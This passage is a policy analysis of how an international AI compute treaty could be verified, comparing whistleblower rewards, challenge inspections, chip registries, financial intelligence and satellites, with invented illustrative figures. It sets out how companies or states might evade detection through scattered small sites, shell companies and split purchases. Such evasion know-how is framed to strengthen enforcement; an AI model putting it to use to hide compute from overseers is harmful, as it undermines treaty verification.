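The closest existing proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, targets chip smuggling. It would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Its Senate sponsors modelled the programme on the SEC's and would pay for it entirely from fines, according to Dakota War College's *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips into China*. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains that the bureau would have 120 days to open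 a secure reporting site and 60 days to begin investigating any credible report. The sponsors say at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled deals worth more than $100 million, so awards could be far larger than in a case about a small training run.

The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. A House version with sponsors from both parties has existed since December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*), but the House does not seem to have voted on it. The bill is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put into the annual defence bill. The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

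People who know about illegal chip exports already have some options in the United States. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, and a Justice Department pilot programme for reports about companies. Laws aimed at AI protect whistleblowers but don't reward them. The EU AI Act extends general EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, and SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk.

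None of these laws covers a training run merely because it is too large. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. In the meantime, the chips bill would indirectly help enforce a future limit, because a smuggler's employee who reports a shipment may also reveal where the chips went.

### More sites, more people who know

Rahman's High rating against non-state actors rests on the large staff that a scattered network needs. The formula used earlier for hidden sites works for people too. If each of *n* insiders independently has the same chance *p* of reporting the project before it finishes, the chance of at least one report is

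P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p* for secret AI projects, so the values used here are invented. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent with 100 insiders and about 39 percent with 500. If *p* is 0.01 percent, the chance with 500 insiders is only about 5 percent. A group of 500 is close in size to the 529 people whom Meta lists as contributors to its Llama 3 models.

The table applies the formula to Rahman's networks, assuming a central team of 20 and two more insiders per site. These figures are also invented. The range for the memory limit comes from the earlier estimates of how many extra sites a 10^25 FLOP run would need under the limit.

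| Run (FLOP) | Sites | Insiders | Chance of a report, *p* = 0.1% | Chance of a report, *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 24 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 88 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10^25 with the memory limit | 57 to 170 | 134 to 360 | 13 to 30% | 1.3 to 3.5% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 1,270 | 72% | 12% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 9,432 | Over 99% | 61% |

The memory limit makes whistleblowing up to about four times as effective against the 10^25 run, though from a low base. It doesn't affect the 10^24 run, because that run's two sites already comply with the limit.

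Rahman assumes a much larger network than most of those he models. He writes of an evader with "hundreds or thousands of nodes", and in his earlier post for MIRI he says distributed training would need tens of thousands, with technicians visiting each one. The largest network in his cost table has fewer than 5,000 sites, and a run at the draft treaty's limit needs two sites. Two people per site may also be too many, since one technician can look after several small machine rooms.

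A programme would have an even chance of exposing the two-site run if it made each of the 24 people behind it about 3 percent likely to report it. For the 34-site run, 0.8 percent would be enough. A good programme might achieve these rates among employees who barely know one another, but probably not among a few friends. The High rating is therefore reasonable for networks of hundreds of sites but too generous for the small networks that could already break the draft's limit.

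These results depend heavily on the invented numbers. The earlier illustration, in which each site had a one in a thousand chance of exposure each month, gave 56 percent for the same 34 sites. Outsiders could also raise the total. Wasil and colleagues include local residents among possible informants, and a landlord might wonder why a small office needs more than 11 kilowatts of electricity around the clock. Sixteen H100s draw that much before counting the servers and cooling. Few landlords would guess the reason, but a well-advertised reward might prompt some to ask.

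The number of insiders may fall as AI takes over more of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* forecasts that automation could shrink the engineering team while people still lead the organisation and maintain the data centres. It also raises the idea of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An evader could remove that training from a model whose weights it held, but the people who did so would be potential informants.

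### Insiders in state programmes

A state can reduce both *n* and *p*. It can lower *n* by putting all its chips in one guarded building, which needs fewer people than hundreds of offices do. It can lower *p* by vetting the staff, watching their communications and threatening their families. When the chances are small, P is roughly *n* × *p*, so a state that makes each insider ten times less likely to talk can employ ten times as many people at the same risk.

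The assumption that staff decide independently whether to speak is also less plausible inside a state programme. Staff chosen for their loyalty may all stay silent for the same reason, so adding more of them would do little to raise the chance that someone reports. A political crisis could instead make many of them willing to talk at once.

Insiders have nevertheless exposed highly secret state weapons programmes. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a huge biological weapons programme that violated the treaty banning such weapons. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, fled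 to Jordan. Iraq then handed UN inspectors a large collection of documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. Kamel returned to Iraq the next year and was killed within days.

The Soviet case gives a rough idea of how small *p* can be. When Pasechnik defected, the treaty had been in force for 14 years and his organisation employed about 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions before then, but little proof. One decisive informant among 30,000 people puts *p* at about 0.003 percent. At that rate, a secret AI programme with 500 staff would have less than a 2 percent chance of exposure.

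The speed of exposure also matters. If a programme has one chance in 14 of being exposed each year, the chance over Rahman's two-year training run is only about 14 percent. Even that may be too high, because the record omits programmes that were never exposed. On the other hand, Pasechnik had no treaty guaranteeing him asylum and no official channel for reporting.

Scher and colleagues expect people in AI to be more willing to talk. They argue that states would sign such a treaty only if fear of superintelligence were already widespread, and that the staff of a secret project might share that fear. This is plausible, but thousands of people kept quiet about biological weapons, which were frightening too. Scher and colleagues suggest that political leaders could make reporting easier by publicly declaring secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. They cite a CIA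 director who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order would help if a ministry had deceived its own government, but staff would have little reason to believe it if the leader who gave it had also approved the project.

### Why Rahman and Scher seem to disagree

Rahman rates whistleblowing High against non-state actors and Low against states. Scher and colleagues appear to say the reverse. In their appendix on locating chips, they rate whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, but very useful to foreign verifiers checking that government's work. They give the same ratings for every cluster size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

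Rahman rates how well a measure would work against a particular kind of evader, while Scher and colleagues rate how much it would help a particular kind of investigator who also has other tools. A government searching at home has sales records, search warrants and the police, so a tip may only confirm what it would have found anyway. Foreign verifiers have few of these, and informants can tell them things they could not learn any other way.

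Both could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a government's other tools would catch a company 90 percent of the time and informants, working independently, would catch it 40 percent of the time. Together they would catch it 94 percent of the time, so the informants add 4 percentage points. Now suppose foreign verifiers would catch a state 20 percent of the time and informants would catch it 10 percent of the time. Together they would catch it 28 percent of the time, so the informants add 8 points. Informants are four times as likely to catch the company, as Rahman's ratings suggest, but they add twice as much to the chance of catching the state, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

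The two also consider different programmes. Rahman attributes his Low rating to jurisdiction, since one state's programme cannot easily reach people inside another state's secret operation. Scher and colleagues assume a treaty under which all parties offer asylum, forbid retaliation and share reporting channels. An international programme should work better than a national one, though a government willing to hide a banned data centre might also break its promise not to punish informants.

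Researchers still disagree about how many insiders would talk. Scher and colleagues think that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would involve enough people to create openings for whistleblowers. Scher's June 2026 paper lists measures against covert projects roughly in order of priority and puts whistleblowers first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The historical cases support Rahman's view of the chance of catching a state in time. They also support Scher and colleagues' view that trying is worthwhile, because each of the three insiders supplied information that outsiders could not get.

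Rahman's burden rating of "Very low" seems right for a programme that waits for people to come forward. Rewards tempt some people to invent accusations, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes paying only for claims that investigators can confirm independently. Compulsory visits to foreign verifiers would place a heavier burden on employees and on companies with secrets to protect.

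Unlike whistleblowing, interviews reach people who have not chosen to talk. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the interviewees' safety. Scher also proposes funding research into better lie detectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against developing them because governments could abuse them, which is a good reason for caution.

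### What one site can reveal

Rahman believes that inspecting a single hidden site could produce evidence about the whole operation, which may be enough to expose the other sites. The serial numbers on its chips could lead inspectors to the seller and the rest of the order. Lease, payroll and network records might identify other sites. In his 10^25 configuration, every site holds a complete copy of the banned model, so inspectors who reached a running machine might find the model there.

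Much of this evidence would disappear quickly, because the operator could switch off the machines, erase the disks and warn the other sites. Rahman adds that newer training methods keep going when some sites drop out, so closing one of 34 sites would remove only about 3 percent of the evader's chips. He therefore recommends visiting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

A government can use its own police to catch a company breaking the limits, and they need a warrant but no treaty. Foreign inspectors would have to use the draft treaty's procedure for challenge inspections. After the Executive Council approves a visit, the host state has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These searches could stop people from removing servers but not from deleting files.

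The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If each site counts separately, inspectors could not visit all 34 sites of the 10^25 network in one year, and the 625-site network would take them more than three decades. This limit matters most when a government quietly protects a company whose chips are in many small offices. It matters little when the host government is helping the inspectors, or when the target is a state programme, which would probably use a few large sites.

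Inspectors also need to know where to go. MIRI suggests that the Council's members could order random inspections as well as visits based on suspicion. If a country had a million buildings that could hold a site, 20 random visits would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any of the 34. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to methods that can identify a suspicious place, but it counts whistleblowing as one of six approaches that might each verify compliance alone.

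### Two precedents that prove less than they seem to

New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Each could make ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Rahman writes that the two countries carried out challenge inspections of each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, but Wasil and colleagues, whose paper he cites, say only that the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year.

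The United States and Russia each used all 18 inspections in New START's first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By October of the second year, the Americans had made 14 visits and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, after about nine years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

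New START inspectors went at short notice to bases that each country had declared, chose a missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). They were checking figures that the two countries had already exchanged. This is a good and encouraging precedent for visits to declared data centres, since rivals let each other's officers into some of their most sensitive bases. But these were not challenge inspections, so they give little evidence of whether either country would admit inspectors to a place it denied using.

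The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher and colleagues modelled their own procedure on this one. But the right has existed since 1997 and, as Scher confirms, no state has ever used it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still has to keep inspectors ready, and member states have repeatedly asked it to maintain and improve that readiness (OPCW, 2025).

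No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although states have had occasion to. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may hold back because a failed inspection would embarrass them, because they would have to reveal how they knew where to look, or because they fear a demand for inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but there is no record of use from which to judge how well it works.

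Inspections would be harder to start under the draft treaty than under the chemical weapons treaty. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the draft, the United States or China could block an inspection with a single vote, and the inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Rahman's Medium rating is hard to justify for these two countries, which are the most likely to have a large secret programme, unless negotiators change the voting rule.

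Nuclear inspection is a less encouraging precedent. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal made its guilt fairly clear, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Other states then knew enough to act, but North Korea still built the bomb.

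### Following the money

Hidden networks are expensive, and large purchases leave records with banks, chip sellers and customs offices. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing their reports with customs data. Scher adds that financial intelligence could detect chip rentals and hiring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would have auditors check an organisation's cash flows for discrepancies. An evader could forge the accounts, but whoever forged them would be another possible informant.

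Rahman compares this with the fight against money laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to report large cash transactions, and criminals sometimes split a sum into smaller amounts to stay below the reporting limit. Splitting a sum this way is itself a crime, and investigators look for it. They could also look for a buyer who splits a large chip order among several sellers. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which a bank's report of suspicious activity uncovered a complicated international bribery scheme and led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

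The method works best against the largest networks. The 10^26 run needs about 75,000 H100s, which is 4 or 5 percent of the 1.5 million to 2 million that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. A private buyer could hardly acquire so many without attracting attention. The 10^24 run needs 32, or about 0.002 percent. At $25,000 each, they cost $800,000, an ordinary business purchase. The 34-site network falls between the two. Each site needs about $450,000 worth of chips, which would not look strange in a single company's accounts, so investigators would have to notice that many small buyers shared an owner or source of funds.

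Shell companies make that connection harder to find, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. A bank can see a payment to a server dealer but may not know what was bought, while the dealer knows about the chips but may not know who controls the buyer, so investigators need both sets of records. A chip registry would make the search much easier by linking serial numbers to buyers. The burden on lawful buyers would depend on the reporting limit. A limit low enough to catch the cheapest violation would produce a report on every university or small company that bought two AI servers.

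Rahman says only that large purchases are easy to detect when private organisations make them in market economies. A state can pay from a classified budget, through banks it supervises, to a chipmaker it controls. Even the $3.8 billion network, paid for over two years, would take only a fraction of one percent of American defence spending. Purchases abroad would still leave traces in foreign banks and sales records, so the method has some use against states that import their chips. A state that makes its own chips could avoid leaving most of these traces.

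### Intelligence services and their mistakes

If a state controls its own banks, police and chip supply, most of the remaining evidence would have to come from foreign intelligence services, which can recruit agents, intercept communications and watch from satellites without its permission. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The draft treaty would create a division to receive such information and protect its sources. Parties would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

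Recruiting agents differs from whistleblowing mainly in who makes the first approach. Scher and colleagues nevertheless rate whistleblowers as more useful abroad than at home, and human intelligence, which they combine with interviews, as more useful at home. This seems to be because a government can question technicians and equipment sellers on its own territory, while foreign verifiers would get only a limited number of interviews, mostly to check what the host had told them. The paper also proposes sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project or look for chip owners willing to rent to one. These would make it risky for a company to hire strangers, but Scher and colleagues think running them across borders would raise serious sovereignty problems.

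AI programmes give intelligence services less to look for than nuclear ones did. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a noticeable physical presence, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. Smaller countries would have to rely on what stronger ones told them. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that the United States and China would each have good reason to watch the other, so a third country might trust their findings. It also lists the difficulty of checking intelligence claims as one of the main disadvantages of intelligence gathering.

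Such claims can do great harm when they are false, as they were in Iraq. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and told it to German intelligence. The US government used his account in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. UN inspectors in Iraq found no such laboratories in the months before the invasion, but it went ahead.

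## Which assumptions decide the order, and do other rankings agree?

Other researchers have assessed many of the same measures, but none ranks them in Rahman's order, mostly because they score different things, such as how soon a measure could start or whether it needs the suspect's permission. The order also depends on who is cheating, how much computing power a dangerous model requires, and how many chips are already missing. Some fairly small changes in these assumptions move the best-rated measure to near the bottom.

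### Ratings by size of cluster

Scher and colleagues come closest to publishing a full ranking. In an appendix to their draft treaty, they rate eleven ways of finding chips, once for a government searching its own territory and once for foreign verifiers checking its work. In the table, 2 means very useful, 1 means somewhat useful but unreliable, and 0 means they did not mark the method as useful. The first figure in each cell is for the government's search and the second is for the foreign verifiers' check. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

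| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Supply-chain tracking | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Inspections | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Storage and compensation | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Satellites and aircraft | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Power monitoring | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
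| Human intelligence, interviews | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Tracking through firmware | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Sting operations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Black-market monitoring | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Whistleblowers | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

They also have a column for a single H100, which they leave empty because they would never try to register one.

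Satellites and power monitoring stop being useful as clusters shrink. A cluster of 16 H100s uses only about as much electricity as 16 average American homes. Black-market monitoring becomes more useful as clusters shrink, presumably because smugglers and repair shops can supply a small site much more easily than a huge one. Stings and compensation, which work on individual owners and dealers, also become more useful.

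These ratings are for bringing all of a country's chips under monitoring, and most owners are honest, so mandatory reporting gets the top mark at every size, although nobody hiding a banned run would file a report. Reporting would still help to catch evaders indirectly, because once the honest owners have declared their chips, an undeclared cluster is suspicious in itself.

The ratings also treat every cluster separately. Each of the 34 sites in Rahman's 10^25 FLOP network would fall in the 16-chip column, and the ratings ignore the chance that one site leads inspectors to the rest. A ministry's secret data centre might fall in the 10,000-chip column, where satellites still work. Companies that hide chips will tend to be on the right of the table and states on the left, so the ratings by size partly reflect who is evading the limits.

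### What the other assessments measure

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates measures by feasibility. "High" means that there is no major technical obstacle, and "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems within a year. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, have low confidence in most of them. A feasible measure may still detect very little. They rate satellite photography High and available within a year, but warn that it probably can't distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

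Scher and Thiergart also set a much stricter standard than Rahman does. They argue that measures against states should aim to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long. Of Rahman's six measures, only a strict bandwidth cap comes near this standard, and he rejects it as unenforceable. Scher and Thiergart accept that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

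*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification without ranking them. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully implemented, is supposed to verify compliance on its own, so a state that lost one would still have five. Satellites are only a supplement. The analysis covers only violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so its claim of redundancy does not apply to the two-site run that breaks the draft treaty's limit with 32 chips.

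Wasil and colleagues (2024) sorted ten methods by whose agreement they need. A state can use five of them alone: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections need the consent of the inspected state, and location tracking and automatic reports from chips need rules that bind the chip makers. The paper also gives ways to evade each of the five unilateral methods. Some are realistic mainly for a state, such as putting a data centre underground or manufacturing chips at home. A company could more easily use shell corporations or keep its staff small. This suggests that satellites and customs data are weaker against states than the general descriptions imply, though Wasil and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

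Ansari chooses among his 20 mechanisms according to the setting. For a domestic regulator, he favours cloud records, customer checks, workload classification, attestation and compute licensing. For a treaty with its own verification body, his core list includes none of these and consists of on-chip meters, proof of training, tamper-proof processors that check chips' work, physical inspection, hardware off-switches and controls on the supply chain.

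The next table compares several of these answers. Effectiveness is Rahman's rating, first against companies and then against states. Usefulness is Scher and colleagues' rating for a 16-chip cluster, first at home and then abroad. Setup times come from Scher and Thiergart, layers from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and consent requirements from Wasil and colleagues.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Usefulness at 16 chips | Time to set up | One of the six layers? | Consent needed from | Do they agree? |
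|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry or sales records | High / Medium, with location checks | 1 / 2 | Under 1 year | No | Nobody, for customs data | On its value, but not on where it helps most |
| Location checks | Rated with the registry | 1 / 1 | 2 to 4 years | No | Chip makers | No: the high rating assumes deployment |
| Whistleblowers | High / Low | 1 / 2 | Under 1 year | Yes | Nobody | On readiness, but not on states |
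| Inspections | Medium / Medium | 1 / 1 | Under 1 year, at declared sites | Only a supplement | Inspected state | Yes: useful but insufficient |
| Satellites | Not rated | 0 / 0 | Under 1 year | Only a supplement | Nobody | Yes: little use for small sites |
| Attestation | Not rated | Not rated | 1 to 4 years | Yes | Chip makers | Yes: promising but unready |

The disagreement about whistleblowers arises largely because catching an evader outright is different from adding to what investigators already know. The registry row shows the same reversal, probably for the same reason. A government has other ways to find a small cluster within its own borders, while foreign verifiers depend on sales records for much of what they know.

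None of these other assessments rates the memory threshold, but Barnett names it as the first response to try if distributed training starts to undermine a treaty. If it failed, he would consider a lower limit on unregistered clusters, help from internet providers, or a search by intelligence agencies.

### Does the government want to catch the evader?

None of these researchers has published a ranking under a range of assumptions. The changes in order described below are inferences from their figures and arguments, made by varying one assumption at a time.

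A government that enforces the limit honestly can use every measure in the "at home" ratings, and its police can run stings and follow chip dealers. If the government shields the evader, these methods fail or even help the evader. This also weakens all three measures that Rahman rates Medium against states, because the suspect government keeps the registry, applies the memory limit and decides whether to admit inspectors. Whistleblowing, which he rates Low, does not need the government's permission, and neither do satellites or financial and customs data, which he does not rate separately.

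An outright refusal to cooperate would therefore probably reverse Rahman's order for states. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence would move to the top, though they would be no more likely to work than before. A registry would still have some value because of sales records held abroad. Rahman says none of these tools would defeat a determined state alone. Barnett counts refusal among the reversible problems because a government can change its mind, but according to his table, eight of the other fourteen problems he identifies make refusal more likely or its effects worse.

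A third possibility, between enforcing and shielding, is that the national government intends to comply but its local officials do not. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, illustrates the difficulty. It would start with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. National regulators independent of politicians would license models above certain sizes and could shut down projects or dissolve companies.

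This plan could fail because of several weaknesses in how China is governed. Its regulators answer to the Party and the state, and they tend to enforce rules in uneven campaigns. A regulator under pressure might overlook one under-reported training run and later find it hard to object to the next. Local officials, whose careers benefit from growth and investment, might protect a laboratory that brings prestige to their province. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported air pollution emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

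In this situation, any measure that relies on local officials would lose value, such as a registry they update or customer checks at a cloud company they support. Central inspection teams, chip makers' sales records and a reporting line to Beijing or abroad would become more valuable. China's civil nuclear industry offers a workable model, where international inspectors operate alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent. A treaty body could also offer local officials equipment and training, which would let its staff see what was happening locally without accusing anyone.

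None of this would help if the Chinese government itself changed its mind. China still relies partly on foreign chips and so has something to lose by breaking a treaty, but this will matter less as its own chip industry improves. The United States has leading AI companies and designs most of the chips, so it might be just as tempted to shield a violator.

### What if many chips are already missing?

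Rahman's high rating for the registry assumes that it covers a large fraction of existing chips. If smuggling and poor records lowered the rating by one level in each column, to Medium against companies and Low against states, three of the other five measures would beat the registry, whereas none does now. Inspections and the memory threshold would do at least as well against companies and better against states, for the same burden. Whistleblowing would do better against companies and equally well against states, with less burden.

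Black-market monitoring and whistleblowing would rank higher, because they can uncover unregistered chips. The memory threshold would remain fairly effective, since it applies to any cluster that inspectors find, whatever its history.

Barnett thinks governments with enough political support could still recover missing chips if they were concentrated in a few hidden facilities, but wide dispersal might be effectively irreversible. Missing chips would also make distributed training and better algorithms more dangerous, because there would be more unmonitored hardware to use them on. These risks are a reason for a regulator with a limited budget to start the registry early, even if location checks come later.

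### New chips, or the ones we have?

Without new hardware, Rahman's best-rated measure is only a list of owners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that evaders could get around the technical layers until research makes much more progress, so personnel-based measures would come first for several years.

The enclosed "guarantee processor" may be quicker to deploy, because engineers could fit it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for location checks would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. But someone would need physical access to every chip to fit it. The device would therefore work well for chips already in declared data centres, but it wouldn't help governments locate hidden chips, because they would have to find those chips before fitting it.

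If secure controls were eventually built into nearly all chips, the order would change again. A chip that blocked banned jobs, or stopped working without a licence, would be much less dangerous in an unauthorised location. Scher and Thiergart think that strong controls could make location checks unnecessary. Bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring would lose any remaining purpose. Whistleblowing would matter less against companies but remain important against states, which could attack the hardware or make chips without the controls.

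### How much time and computing does a dangerous model take?

Two numbers determine how large a hidden cluster has to be: the computation a dangerous model takes and the time the evader is willing to wait. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a single building would need this many H100s:

| Computation for a dangerous model (FLOP) | H100s for a two-year run | H100s for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|
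| 10^23 | 2 | 7 |
| 10^24 | 16 | 64 |
| 10^25 | 160 | 640 |
| 10^26 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

At 10^26 FLOP, regulators could raise the registration threshold from 16 H100s to 1,600, and a single unregistered cluster would still need two years to train a dangerous model. If clusters a hundred times larger are a hundred times rarer, as in the earlier illustration, 99 percent of the owners would no longer have to register. Regulators might prefer a threshold between the two, because an evader could link several clusters of 1,600. An evader limited to 16-chip sites would need thousands of them, and whistleblowers, chip records and financial intelligence work best against operations with that many sites.

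Satellites would gain less than one might expect, because a patient state could probably train a 10^26 model without building anything that looks unusual from above. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. At the same power per chip, the two-year run at 10^26 would draw about 2 megawatts and the six-month run about 8. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, and if that continued, the six-month run would need less than 1 megawatt after five years.

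With a limit of 10^23 operations, nearly everything on Rahman's list fails. One ordinary server with eight H100s could complete a training run that large in under five months. The memory threshold would never apply, because the best model for that much computation has about 29 billion parameters and fits on the same server. Three or four friends could run the project, so there would be few potential whistleblowers. Keeping the two-year margin would mean registering anyone with two chips, which is close to the column that Scher and colleagues left empty. The remaining measures are a register of every chip, licences built into the hardware and limits on research. Ansari cites a warning from Puri that thresholds low enough to catch miniature AI systems would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business work.

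A shorter time limit does not make a scattered network safer for the evader. To do the 34-site network's work in six months instead of two years, an evader needs at least 136 sites. If each site has the same small chance of exposure every month, the two networks are equally likely to be exposed, with a chance of about 56 percent in the earlier illustration. The faster network also needs roughly 2,200 chips instead of 544, which should give the registry and financial investigators a better chance of detecting it.

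Slow procedures would still work less well. A six-month training run would end long before the draft timetable's deadline for finding the smallest clusters, and inspectors would have less time to follow up a tip with a visit.

A state with one guarded building is less likely to be exposed if it shortens the run. The shorter run needs four times the chips but hardly four times the staff. At the rate of exposure that the Soviet case suggested, the risk would fall from about 14 percent to less than 4 percent. Rahman already ranks whistleblowing as weak against states, and a shorter run would make it weaker.

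### Routes that need no hidden network

Rahman's order does not apply to other evasion routes. If the evader runs a banned job on declared chips, the registry and location checks show nothing wrong, and the memory threshold is irrelevant because the cluster is registered anyway. Attestation, network taps and power sensors then become the main defence. If the evader rents chips from several cloud providers, customer checks and pooled records matter most.

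Informants are the measure that holds up best if evaders change routes. Of the seven routes compared earlier, informants could at least partly reveal six, inspections five, a registry with location checks four, and thresholds, traffic monitoring and attestation two each. This count is crude because it gives rare routes the same weight as common ones, and partial clues the same weight as full exposure. Even so, it supports funding a whistleblower programme before anyone knows which route evaders will choose.

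Informants would miss a capable model trained lawfully below the limit. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, describes several ways to get one. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1 percent of what it cost to train, or use a large model to teach a smaller one (distillation). Publicly available models above the draft treaty's limit could serve as teachers. No measure on Rahman's list addresses this, so the only remaining controls are the treaty's cap on further training of older models and its restrictions on research. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which would burden individuals far more than registering a server does.

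### Can anyone govern distributed computing?

Some sceptics think that reordering these measures misses the point. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing. In Ansari's summary, governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. He accepts that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

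One reply is that the controls need not cover all computing. The draft treaty targets specialised chips made in a few factories, and Scher and Thiergart note that more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. Controls on chip supply still apply when the chips are scattered.

This reply is weaker if ordinary graphics cards are enough. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice anyone who pooled consumer hardware on a large scale, but the pool need not be large. If each node worked as fast as the 330 that trained Pluralis-8B, and coordinating more machines caused no losses, about 700 nodes could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. A modest company could buy that many. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 70,000, which would be much harder to hide.

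Mueller's objection is therefore strong at the draft treaty's limit and much weaker at a limit a hundred times higher. Barnett, who wants such a treaty, accepts that limits on compute could eventually become unworkable. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about whether governments can act before then. He considers continued progress in algorithms one of the few problems on his list that are almost impossible to reverse.
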